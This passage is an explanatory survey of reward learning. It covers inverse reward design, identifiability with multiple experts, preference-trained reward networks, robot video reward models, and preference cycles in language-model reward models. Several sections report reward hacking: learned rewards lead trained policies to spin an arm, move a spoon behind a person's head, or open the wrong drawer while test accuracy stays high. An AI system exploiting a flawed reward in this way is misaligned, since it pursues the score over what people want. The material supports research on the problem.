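The robot can also be certain of lava's reward even when lava looks different from every terrain it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would struggle if the robot recorded terrain as colours. Suppose it records the amounts of red and green, with dirt at (0.6, 0.3), grass at (0, 0.5), targets at (1, 1) and lava at (1, 0). The only weights that give dirt a reward of 0.1 and grass a reward of -0.2 are about 0.37 on red and -0.4 on green. Those weights give lava a reward of 0.37, well above dirt, with no uncertainty. They also give targets -0.03 instead of +1, so in this case the robot could at least notice that its rewards don't fit.

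A designer can therefore help by letting the robot record more than the written reward uses. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of true rewards the robot considers need not match the set of rewards the designer can write. Alice can still write her reward in terms of three terrains while the robot considers rewards over 50 measurements.

Hadfield-Menell describes a related experiment in the AXRP interview. In each round, a simulated robot received an order and could either obey it or follow its own estimate of what the person wanted. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. When enough features were missing, the robot could disobey in the first round, and in general it never really recovered.

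### Objections to a cautious robot

A cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar cell whether what it holds is good or bad. If the cell held a pot of gold, the five samples would be the same and the robot would still go around, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Recording more features makes the robot more cautious. If 25 features never varied in training and all equal 1 in a new place, the standard deviation there is 5, even if the owner cares about none of them. A robot with a long list of features could end up avoiding every new place.

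*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the robot propose environments in which the plausible rewards disagree, and the designer responds with a new written reward. With a simulated designer and six starting environments, this method gave better rewards than the original written one. It also beat proposing environments at random or by how difficult they looked (p < 0.05). Some of the useful environments looked easy but contained an edge case that triggered bad behaviour. The method is a good solution for the gold and the 25 harmless features, but it doesn't help with lava that looks like dirt, because the plausible rewards all agree about it.

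The prior also needs more attention than it got. In the reviews that the conference NIPS (2017) published with *Inverse Reward Design*, one reviewer asked what to do about the prior. This matters here because everything the robot believes about lava comes from the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the cautious value of lava in the first row is -0.2, so the robot crosses the lava instead of going around it, which carries a penalty of 0.5.

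Another reviewer wanted a discussion of computational complexity. With the sampled version of Z(w), the robot has to solve the training environment again for every candidate reward. That is feasible on a small grid, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a bottleneck and suggest using approximate planners.

IRD also relies on the robot knowing which maps the designer tested her reward on and which other rewards she could have written. If Alice's park had contained lava on a shortcut and her reward had sent the robot across it, that would be evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot that wrongly believes she tested on such a map draws the same conclusion from a reward that left lava out.

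*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this kind of error with demonstrations, using robots that recorded lava correctly. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which touched lava, while the robot assumed that a route avoiding lava had also been an option. The robot inferred a badly wrong reward, and its route scored 0.67 lower than if it had known the person's real options. In tests with random sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong assumption often did no harm, but one type occasionally led to very large losses. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what it should.

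### Watching experts in several environments

A robot can reduce its uncertainty about the reward by observing experts in more than one environment, instead of planning around it. Skalse and Abate showed that two rewards can both fit the behaviour seen in one environment and disagree completely in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a second environment removes this ambiguity.

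They assume that each expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and that the learner knows the expert's complete policy π and the transition function τ. Any reward that explains a single expert then has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) - γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where λ is the size of the bonus and the sum runs over next states s′. The function v gives the long-run value of each state, and *any* choice of v yields a reward that explains the expert perfectly. With 100 states, that leaves 100 free numbers.

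A second expert with the same reward but different transitions, or a different discount factor, gives another equation of this form with its own v. Since r is the same in both, we can set the two right-hand sides equal for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 linear equations in 200 unknowns, the values of the two v's at each state. These equations can never determine the arbitrary constant in the reward, so the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 199, or 2|S| - 1 for |S| states.

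Rolland and colleagues checked this condition on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Two experts with different discount factors on the same grid were also enough to recover it. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required.

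No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the wind. Adding 5 to the reward of every windy step doesn't change how any expert behaves, because their actions don't affect the wind. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the wind stays beyond anyone's control.

Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. Watching experts in two environments is enough to plan optimally in a third if and only if also watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind, the learner never identified the reward, but experts in four environments with different winds were enough to plan optimally under any other wind distribution. They conjecture that the number of environments needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

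Restricting the reward to known features makes identification much easier. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment. That was enough to recover the weights exactly, as 1, 1 and -1.

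The result holds only if the assumption does. If the firm's owners also cared about something else, such as avoiding layoffs, three weights might not explain both experts. The equations would then have no solution if the policies were known exactly, which would be a useful warning, but if the policies were estimated from data, the mismatch could be mistaken for noise.

The version without features doesn't need to assume that any two states are alike, but it needs a lot of data, because the learner has to know what the expert would do in every state, including in the middle of the lava. The robot's model must also already include lava as a separate state.

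### Choosing where to watch

Villin and colleagues use sampled demonstrations instead of complete policies, but they assume more about the reward, which must be a weighted sum of known features with weights of limited size. They also assume that the expert behaves optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, though an extension allows some error in this assumption.

For each available environment, the learner computes a matrix that measures how strongly the best behaviour there responds to changes in the reward weights. It adds up the matrices for the environments it has already used, and the total shows which weights, or combinations of weights, are already well estimated. The learner then selects the environment that would add most to this total for the next demonstration. Because the calculation depends on the current estimate of the reward, the version with a guarantee cycles through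 all the environments before it starts choosing.

They tested this on 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals. A learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that a learner cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The first learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert moves at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

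The advantage carried over to the test on 1,000 unseen environments described earlier. When the training environments differed unevenly, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for the learner that chose from the start, 0.136 for the one that cycled first, and 0.196 for the one that only cycled.

If lava has its own feature and only one of the available environments contains lava, only that environment can provide information about lava's weight. This gives the learner a strong reason to choose it, as long as the expert could enter the lava there. If none of the environments contains lava, its weight is arbitrary. IRD would at least pass this uncertainty on to a cautious planner, but this learner returns a single reward.

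If lava has the same features as dirt, the method can't identify an environment with lava as especially informative. If the learner happens to choose that environment anyway, the expert detours around some patches of apparent dirt and not others, which no weights on those features can explain.

Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural networks by using the last hidden layer as the feature map. Whether lava and dirt look alike would then depend on how the network was trained.

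## Neural networks that learn their own features from preferences

In most neural networks, the last layer is a weighted sum of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. A network that outputs a reward therefore still has the form r(s) = w·φ(s), like the reward in Abbeel and Ng's highway driving experiment, with φ(s) being the numbers from the earlier layers. But training sets φ and w at the same time, so nobody specifies the features by hand. Two states get the same reward if the earlier layers give them the same features.

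Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, brought such networks to real robots. Until then, designers had supplied detailed features, such as the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow for a robot that played table tennis. Finn and colleagues gave a network the robot's raw state and trained it with the maximum-entropy objective. The hard part is the sum Z over all trajectories, which they estimate from M samples drawn with probability q:

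Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(-c(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

Here c is the learned cost, which is the negative of the reward. The estimate is poor if the samples miss the low-cost trajectories. The method therefore alternates between updating the cost and training the robot to lower it. It uses the robot's attempts as the next samples. With this method, a robot learned to place a dish gently in a rack.

Finn and colleagues warn that learned costs can "lack the structure typically imposed by hand-designed features", so they add two penalties to restrain the network. For difficult tasks with few demonstrations, they suggest keeping the learned policy, because the cost may not be good everywhere. Keeping the policy is sensible for placing dishes in the same rack, but not for reusing the reward in a new setting.

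Part of the similarity assumption now lies in the network's architecture. In the environment-edit experiments described earlier, one of Ngui and colleagues' networks received each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop left changes this input in the same way as moving the hand right, so the network could learn from either. Two other networks had to infer such relations from the layout of the scene. They learned to avoid too wide an area around the laptop, but they were better at ignoring the laptop when the robot carried a closed cup. The rest of the assumption comes from the training data and procedure, where it is harder to find.

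### High test scores and a spinning arm

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what networks learn from comparisons between trajectories. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories of varying quality, which form 52,326 pairs. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, then trained a small network to learn a reward from these labels using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with only two options. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

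| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward of the two policies | True reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 | -42.7 and -5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 | -27.4 and 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 | -47.2 and 248.4 |

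In every task, the learned reward gives the worse policy the higher score, so the error is in the reward rather than in the reinforcement learning.

The reaching arm folds up and spins very fast. The feeding robot moves the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. It does this because the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a shorter distance between them. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the face from the front, where the two measures agree. The scratching robot keeps its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

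### How optimisation breaks a correlation

In the reaching data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how such a weak correlation can ruin a policy while barely affecting the test score.

Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the target, and the learned reward adds 0.02 times the speed of the joints. Between pairs of training trajectories, the differences in distance and speed are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The learned reward then ranks 97% of pairs correctly, because speed rarely contributes enough to change the order. But an arm that spins at a speed of 200 gains 4 units of reward, more than the 3 units it loses by missing the target by a distance of 3.

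Speed and accuracy were correlated in the training pairs because nobody had tried to exploit the correlation. The test pairs come from the same source, so they test the correlation only at ordinary speeds. A policy trained on the learned reward is optimized to increase that reward, and speed is easier to raise than accuracy, so training can make the policy faster without making it more accurate.

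Tien and colleagues measured how far each policy's states and actions had moved from the training data. The shift was usually larger when the reward was worse, but not always. In the feeding task, for example, the shift grew when they removed irrelevant inputs.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to a well-known result from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. The training reward in CoinRun was correct and the policy generalised badly, whereas in reward confusion the reward is wrong, so training a better policy on it doesn't help.

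### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues varied several factors, including the number of distractors among the network's inputs. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it uses, but the network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The more of these distractors the researchers removed, the better the resulting policy became.

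Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the true reward depends on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The network had the right feature but hadn't learned that 10 centimetres behind the mouth is as bad as 10 centimetres in front of it, which a list of relevant features would not have specified.

Noisy answers also made the policies far worse. The researchers simulated people who sometimes preferred the worse trajectory, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This noise mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, and accuracy on new pairs was at least as high as with perfect answers. A larger network didn't reliably help. In one comparison, its reward was closer to the true one on the training data but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited.

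A missing feature had the clearest effect. With full information about the food, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time in this test. When the researchers hid the food from both the reward network and the policy, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore feed someone without seeing the food, but the reward network couldn't learn from comparisons that the food mattered.

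Learning failed on the scratching task even with perfect answers, no distractors, more data and larger networks. Adding a hand-made feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch improved performance sharply. The network already had the information needed to compute this feature but didn't learn to.

Two obvious remedies failed in preliminary tests. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made the problem worse, because the penalty came from another trained network that the policy could also exploit. When new comparisons were collected from the current policy over 50 rounds, test error stayed low but the policy still performed poorly.

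Preference learning doesn't always fail in this way. In a simulated running task, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The task's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The networks in these experiments were small and trained from scratch. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two large models trained on many robot videos, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one.

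Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success higher than an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

The initial policy succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. Luo and colleagues then trained it on different rewards.

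| Reward used for training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of whether the task succeeded | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Someone who checked only Robometer's accuracy and the rising success rate would have concluded that all was well.

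The initial policy was already opening the wrong drawer, so this failure, unlike the spinning arm, doesn't require unfamiliar behaviour. With a penalty for departing from the initial policy, the best new policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(c × score), where a weaker penalty means a larger c. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the other attempts. If every attempt got the average score of its group, c = 2 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. A stronger penalty would reduce the increase in wrong-drawer failures, but also the increase in successes.

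This calculation needs only attempts by the initial policy, so it can serve as a warning before training. Luo and colleagues found that its predictions held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance. In a task where a robot had to stack a red cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated the error in the other two. The effect also carried over to a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 24% of 120 trials after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

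The repair in the last row of the table is a similarity assumption that the researchers added by hand. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing. The repair works because nobody in this task cared about the other objects. But if the robot knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the new images show the vase upright, so the score doesn't reflect the fall.

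In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that all three current robot reward models they examined gave too much reward to unsafe, clumsy or superficially successful behaviour. They blame a shortage of recorded failures, which robotics groups often filter out or do not share, and report that adding even a modest number helped. Luo and colleagues likewise recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

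### Asking people which behaviours are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, try to get the features from people before learning any reward. They show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. The network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two trajectories is d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) - φ(ξ₂)‖². If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

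max(d(A, B) - d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) - d(B, C) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least α. Suppose φ outputs a single number, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, and α is 1. The first term is zero because A is already closer to B than to C by more than the margin. The second is 1 - 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, so training moves B towards A and away from C. After this stage, φ stays fixed, and a second network learns each person's reward from pairwise preferences, with φ's output as its input.

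Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in simulation on a small grid and a seven-joint arm whose trajectories each consist of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about four features, such as the distance to a laptop and whether the cup was upright. With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL's output predicted these features better than the alternatives did, and the rewards built on it ranked new trajectories more accurately. With only 100 questions, SIRL did no better than chance on the arm.

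One of the alternatives, a network with random, untrained weights, often beat networks that the researchers had first trained on other people's preferences. Their explanation is that the trained networks had picked up features that merely correlated with the preferences, which is worse than starting with no particular features. This agrees with Tien and colleagues' findings.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm. The network trained on their similarity answers predicted the two relevant features with half the error of a random network (p < 0.0001). It also led to better predictions of their preferences (p = 0.02), even for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.04). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Most participants had a technical background, and the researchers told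 them beforehand which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show whether people would bring up the right features unprompted.

### Do similar behaviours have similar value?

SIRL assumes that two behaviours seem alike to a person when they agree on everything the person cares about. One advantage of SIRL is that a similarity question isn't tied to one task. Someone who wants the arm to stay high because of smoke in the kitchen reveals nothing about the laptop through their preferences, but may still consider the laptop when judging similarity.

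However, small differences between trajectories can matter a lot. Suppose one trajectory passes a centimetre from a full glass, another knocks it over, and a third goes around the other side of the table. Many people would say the first two are most alike, because the movements are. Training then gives those two similar features, even though one is harmless and the other causes a spill. Because the network stays fixed afterwards, the learned reward may be unable to separate them. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the network keeps two equally good routes apart, the robot only needs some extra comparisons to learn that they are equally good.

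Similarity also depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who objected to treating similarity as a distance because people's judgements change with context and can be asymmetric, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances can match human judgements very well if the weight on each dimension changes with context. SIRL learns a single distance measure for all contexts, although how close a mug is to a laptop matters more when the mug is full. Some participants said they struggled to trade off the two features when judging similarity, which suggests that their answers partly reflected what they wanted.

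*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses the same kind of three-way comparison to define how well a robot's visual representation matches a person's. Even a perfect match would determine only which pairs are closer than others, so the robot would still have to learn from preferences how much worse a spilled glass is than a long detour.

### Features named in words

People can also say directly which features matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) has them describe the features that led to a choice, but assumes that the robot can match their words to the right parts of its input. More recent methods use a language model to do this matching.

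In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm hands over a mug. Its state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the objects and the person. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the network if its reward changes when it shouldn't:

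loss = IRL loss + λ Σ (1 - mⱼ) × |r(s with noise in number j) - r(s)|

This makes the similarity assumption visible again, since anyone can read the list of relevant numbers. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that only gave the network the instruction as an extra input. On a real robot arm, the gap between the trajectories it chose and the best available ones was 45% smaller.

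Marking an irrelevant number as relevant leaves the network as free as it was before, but marking a relevant number as irrelevant trains it to ignore something the person cares about. With clear instructions, GPT-4o missed none of the relevant numbers, and 79% of those it marked as relevant were correct. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 53% of those it marked as relevant were correct. When another model first inferred from the demonstration what the person meant, 71% of the numbers marked as relevant were correct, but 12% of the relevant numbers were missed, so this step did not reduce the more dangerous error. The penalty tolerates some labelling mistakes, but a version that set all supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero did poorly with GPT-4o's labels.

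*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Deleting irrelevant features isn't always enough. In that paper's grid worlds, asking the model to delete irrelevant features from an exhaustive list scored a perfect 1.00 when the task required nothing else, but as little as 0.43 when the list needed other changes.

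*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a reason to each comparison. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, which is always red during training in some tasks and always blue in others. The researchers then swap the colours. The table gives the accuracy of rewards learned from camera images.

| Training | Picking up, familiar colours | Picking up, swapped colours | Pulling, familiar colours | Pulling, swapped colours |
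|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 83% | 17% | 100% | 5% |
| Four tasks together | 87% | 53% | 100% | 59% |
| Four tasks together, with reasons | 98% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is far worse than guessing, which means the network relied almost entirely on colour. Recent work therefore still supports Tien and colleagues' main finding that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to which feature a network has learned.

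The method turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's feature space, and trains the network so that only differences along this direction explain the preference. On a single task, this wouldn't rule out colour, because the network could learn to place redness along the direction labelled "larger" and still fit every comparison. With several tasks, the same direction has to explain a preference for red cubes in one and blue cubes in another, which is easier if it represents size than if it represents colour. The reasons therefore help rule out colour only when the data is varied enough. They also came from a computer program that always gave the true reason, whereas real people may be vaguer or mistaken.

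*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar separation to reward models for text, where the irrelevant features include response length.

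## Language-model reward models and the responses they cannot tell apart

Reward models for text have the same structure as the robot networks in the previous section. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and use the remaining layers to turn a prompt x and a response y into a vector φ(x, y). A small "head" g then turns the vector into a number:

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y))

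The head is often just a weighted sum. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward to those choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Bradley–Terry models remain the default, though the developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced theirs with a language model that grades responses against a rubric.

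As with the robots, inputs with the same vector get the same reward. If φ gives "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" the same vector, no head can score one above the other, however many human comparisons it is trained on. Exact matches are rare in practice, but a smooth head also gives nearly equal rewards to nearly equal vectors.

The natural remedy is a richer representation that separates more responses. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that this remedy has a drawback when the comparisons come from people who disagree.

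### Three responses in a circle

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but their majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dong and colleagues' example has the same proportions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference for A over B requires A's reward to be log 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's. The same preference for B over C and for C over A requires B's reward to be 0.69 higher than C's, and C's to be 0.69 higher than A's. These three differences add up to about 2.08, but the differences around a cycle of three fixed numbers always add up to 0, so no reward fits all three comparisons.

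Suppose responses A, B and C have two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively. If φ records only the first feature, A and C have the same vector, so the model must predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. If φ records both features, it separates all three responses, but the reward model still cannot represent the cycle in people's preferences.

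### Splitting the loss

Dong and colleagues measure the excess loss, which is the reward model's training loss L(r) minus L\*, the loss of a predictor that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response to each other. Let p̄ be that share for a given pair. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that have the same two vectors, and let F(Δr) be the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the difference in reward. Then

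L(r) - L\* = E[D(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[D(p̃ ‖ F(Δr))]

where D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1-p) log((1-p)/(1-q)) measures how badly the probability q predicts p.

The term E[D(p̄ ‖ p̃)] is the embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people distinguish. The term E[D(p̃ ‖ F(Δr))] is the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single reward. The split is exact because the reward depends only on the vectors. It predicts the same preference for every pair of responses with the same two vectors, so only the average of p̄ over those pairs affects how well the reward fits.

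They also prove a lower bound:

L(r) - L\* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P

Here e is the average of (p̄ - p̃)². P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by a margin of at least δ, meaning it gets at least ½ + δ of the preferences. Each cycle has a weight of at most ¼, or less if one of its three comparisons is very one-sided. The constant ℓ is log((1+2δ)/(1-2δ)), the reward difference that corresponds to a margin of δ.

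The numbers below come from applying the split and the bound to the three responses, with δ = 1/6. The two responses in each pair are independent random draws, so a third of the pairs compare a response with itself. In both rows, the best reward gives all three responses the same score.

| What the vector records | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
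| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The richer vector moves all of the loss from one column to the other. The total stays the same, but the lower bound falls by two thirds.

### Can a richer representation make the fit worse?

Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than one of intermediate size, but the split alone doesn't support this. If a longer vector contains all the information in a shorter one, a head can ignore the extra information and compute any reward it could compute from the shorter vector. With an unrestricted head and unlimited data, lengthening the vector in this way therefore never raises the lowest achievable total. If the agreement cost goes up, the embedding loss must go down by at least as much.

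Dong and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a rise in the total, because it covers only rewards whose predictions are no more one-sided than p̃. That set of rewards changes with the representation, so a richer vector can exclude a reward that a coarser one allowed. They call this restriction mild, but ordinary training doesn't impose it.

They also prove less about P than about e. If a longer vector keeps every distinction that a shorter one made, e can't increase, but for P they prove only that a lower bound can't decrease. That bound subtracts 3e/δ² from a quantity that is at most ¼. With δ = 0.1, the bound is negative, and so uninformative, unless the root-mean-square difference between p̃ and p̄ is less than about 3 percentage points.

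P itself can fall as the representation gets richer, because merging responses can create a preference cycle. Suppose nine answers are numbered from 1 to 9 by quality, and everyone almost always prefers the higher number. A poor representation gives one vector to answers 2, 4 and 9, another to 1, 6 and 8, and a third to 3, 5 and 7. An answer from {2, 4, 9} beats one from {1, 6, 8} in five of the nine possible pairings. {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7} by the same margin, and so does {3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9}. This cycle arises even though people agree about the answers, and it disappears once φ separates all nine.

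A richer representation can still do harm when data are limited, because the model has fewer comparisons from which to learn each distinction. It also matters which pairs people compare. Dong and colleagues assume that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, so every pair comes up. Suppose people instead compare only A with B and B with C. A reward that falls by 0.69 at each step fits these comparisons perfectly but predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 33% do.

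### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data and three real datasets. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator share part of a ranking but differ in a way that produces cycles when pooling their preferences. The representation is a string of random binary digits, revealed one at a time. The real datasets contain joke ratings (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). For these, the representation is a vector from a pretrained sentence encoder.

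On all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, showed the same pattern.

The two terms move in opposite directions, which is good evidence that finer representations expose disagreement in real preference data. The intermediate minimum is harder to interpret. The researchers used gradient descent on the pooled preferences to fit one score to each group of responses that share a vector. If the representations were nested as the theory assumes, a complete fit could not get worse with more dimensions, so the rise after the minimum may come from incomplete fitting. In the DPO tests, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so a coarser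 grouping can do better just because averaging cancels some of the policy's errors.

These experiments also don't involve training a full language-model reward model. In such a model, nearly every response has its own vector, so the embedding loss is close to zero and almost all the excess counts as agreement cost. That includes errors caused by a head too simple to use the vector well, which are unrelated to disagreement between people.

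Dong and colleagues give a more explicit version of the bound under a further assumption, that each person values similar responses similarly:

|u(y) - u(y′)| ≤ L × d(y, y′)^α

Here u is the person's utility, d could be the share of words that differ, and L and α are constants. If φ merges only responses within a distance ε, then e is at most L²ε^(2α)/4. The proof therefore assumes that similar responses have similar utilities, which is a weak assumption, as the tablets example shows. Suppose changing one word in a hundred can change the utility by 5. With α = 1, L must be at least 500, and for ε = 0.01 the bound on e is 6.25. But e is an average of squared differences between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 even without this bound.

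Training φ and the head together may not find a good balance. Dong and colleagues study a loop that fits the reward, makes high-scoring responses more common, and repeats. Nothing in the loop forces either e or the number of cycles down. It can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, since otherwise the better-scoring ones would keep becoming more common. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose. However, the loop leaves out the penalty that developers commonly add to keep the language model close to its original version. With that penalty, the loop could settle even when the remaining responses have different rewards.

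### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers discuss another version of the nine-answer case, in which one person's preferences look cyclic until someone describes the options more finely. The best-known example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Filipović (2024) examines it in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay in.

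These preferences form a cycle if "staying at home" is one outcome, but not if staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a separate outcome. Maurice then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as staying at home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

A standard reward model can't make this distinction. It scores each option separately, so staying at home gets the same vector whichever option Maurice turned down. A model that takes both options as input could treat the two cases differently, but it could then fit any set of pairwise choices, including random ones.

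Broome raised the same problem for theories of rationality. Filipović illustrates it with Herb, who only wants a good return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle and he is consistent. Any cycle can be removed by dividing outcomes this way, so the rule against cyclic preferences no longer excludes any preferences.

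Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the mere presence of Volkswagen would not. Readers disagree even about how the test applies to Maurice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes it to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović thinks they differ if staying at home really would be cowardly.

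The test is useful for language models that judge two responses shown together. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites findings that such judges are sensitive to the order of the options. They in effect treat the same answer as a different outcome when it is shown second instead of first, and few people would say that the order justifies a preference. It is less clear whether length does, since a reader in a hurry has a good reason to prefer a short answer.

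Broome aimed his argument at moderate Humeans, whom *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines as people who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. They can't accept Broome's test, because it requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes, whatever they actually prefer.

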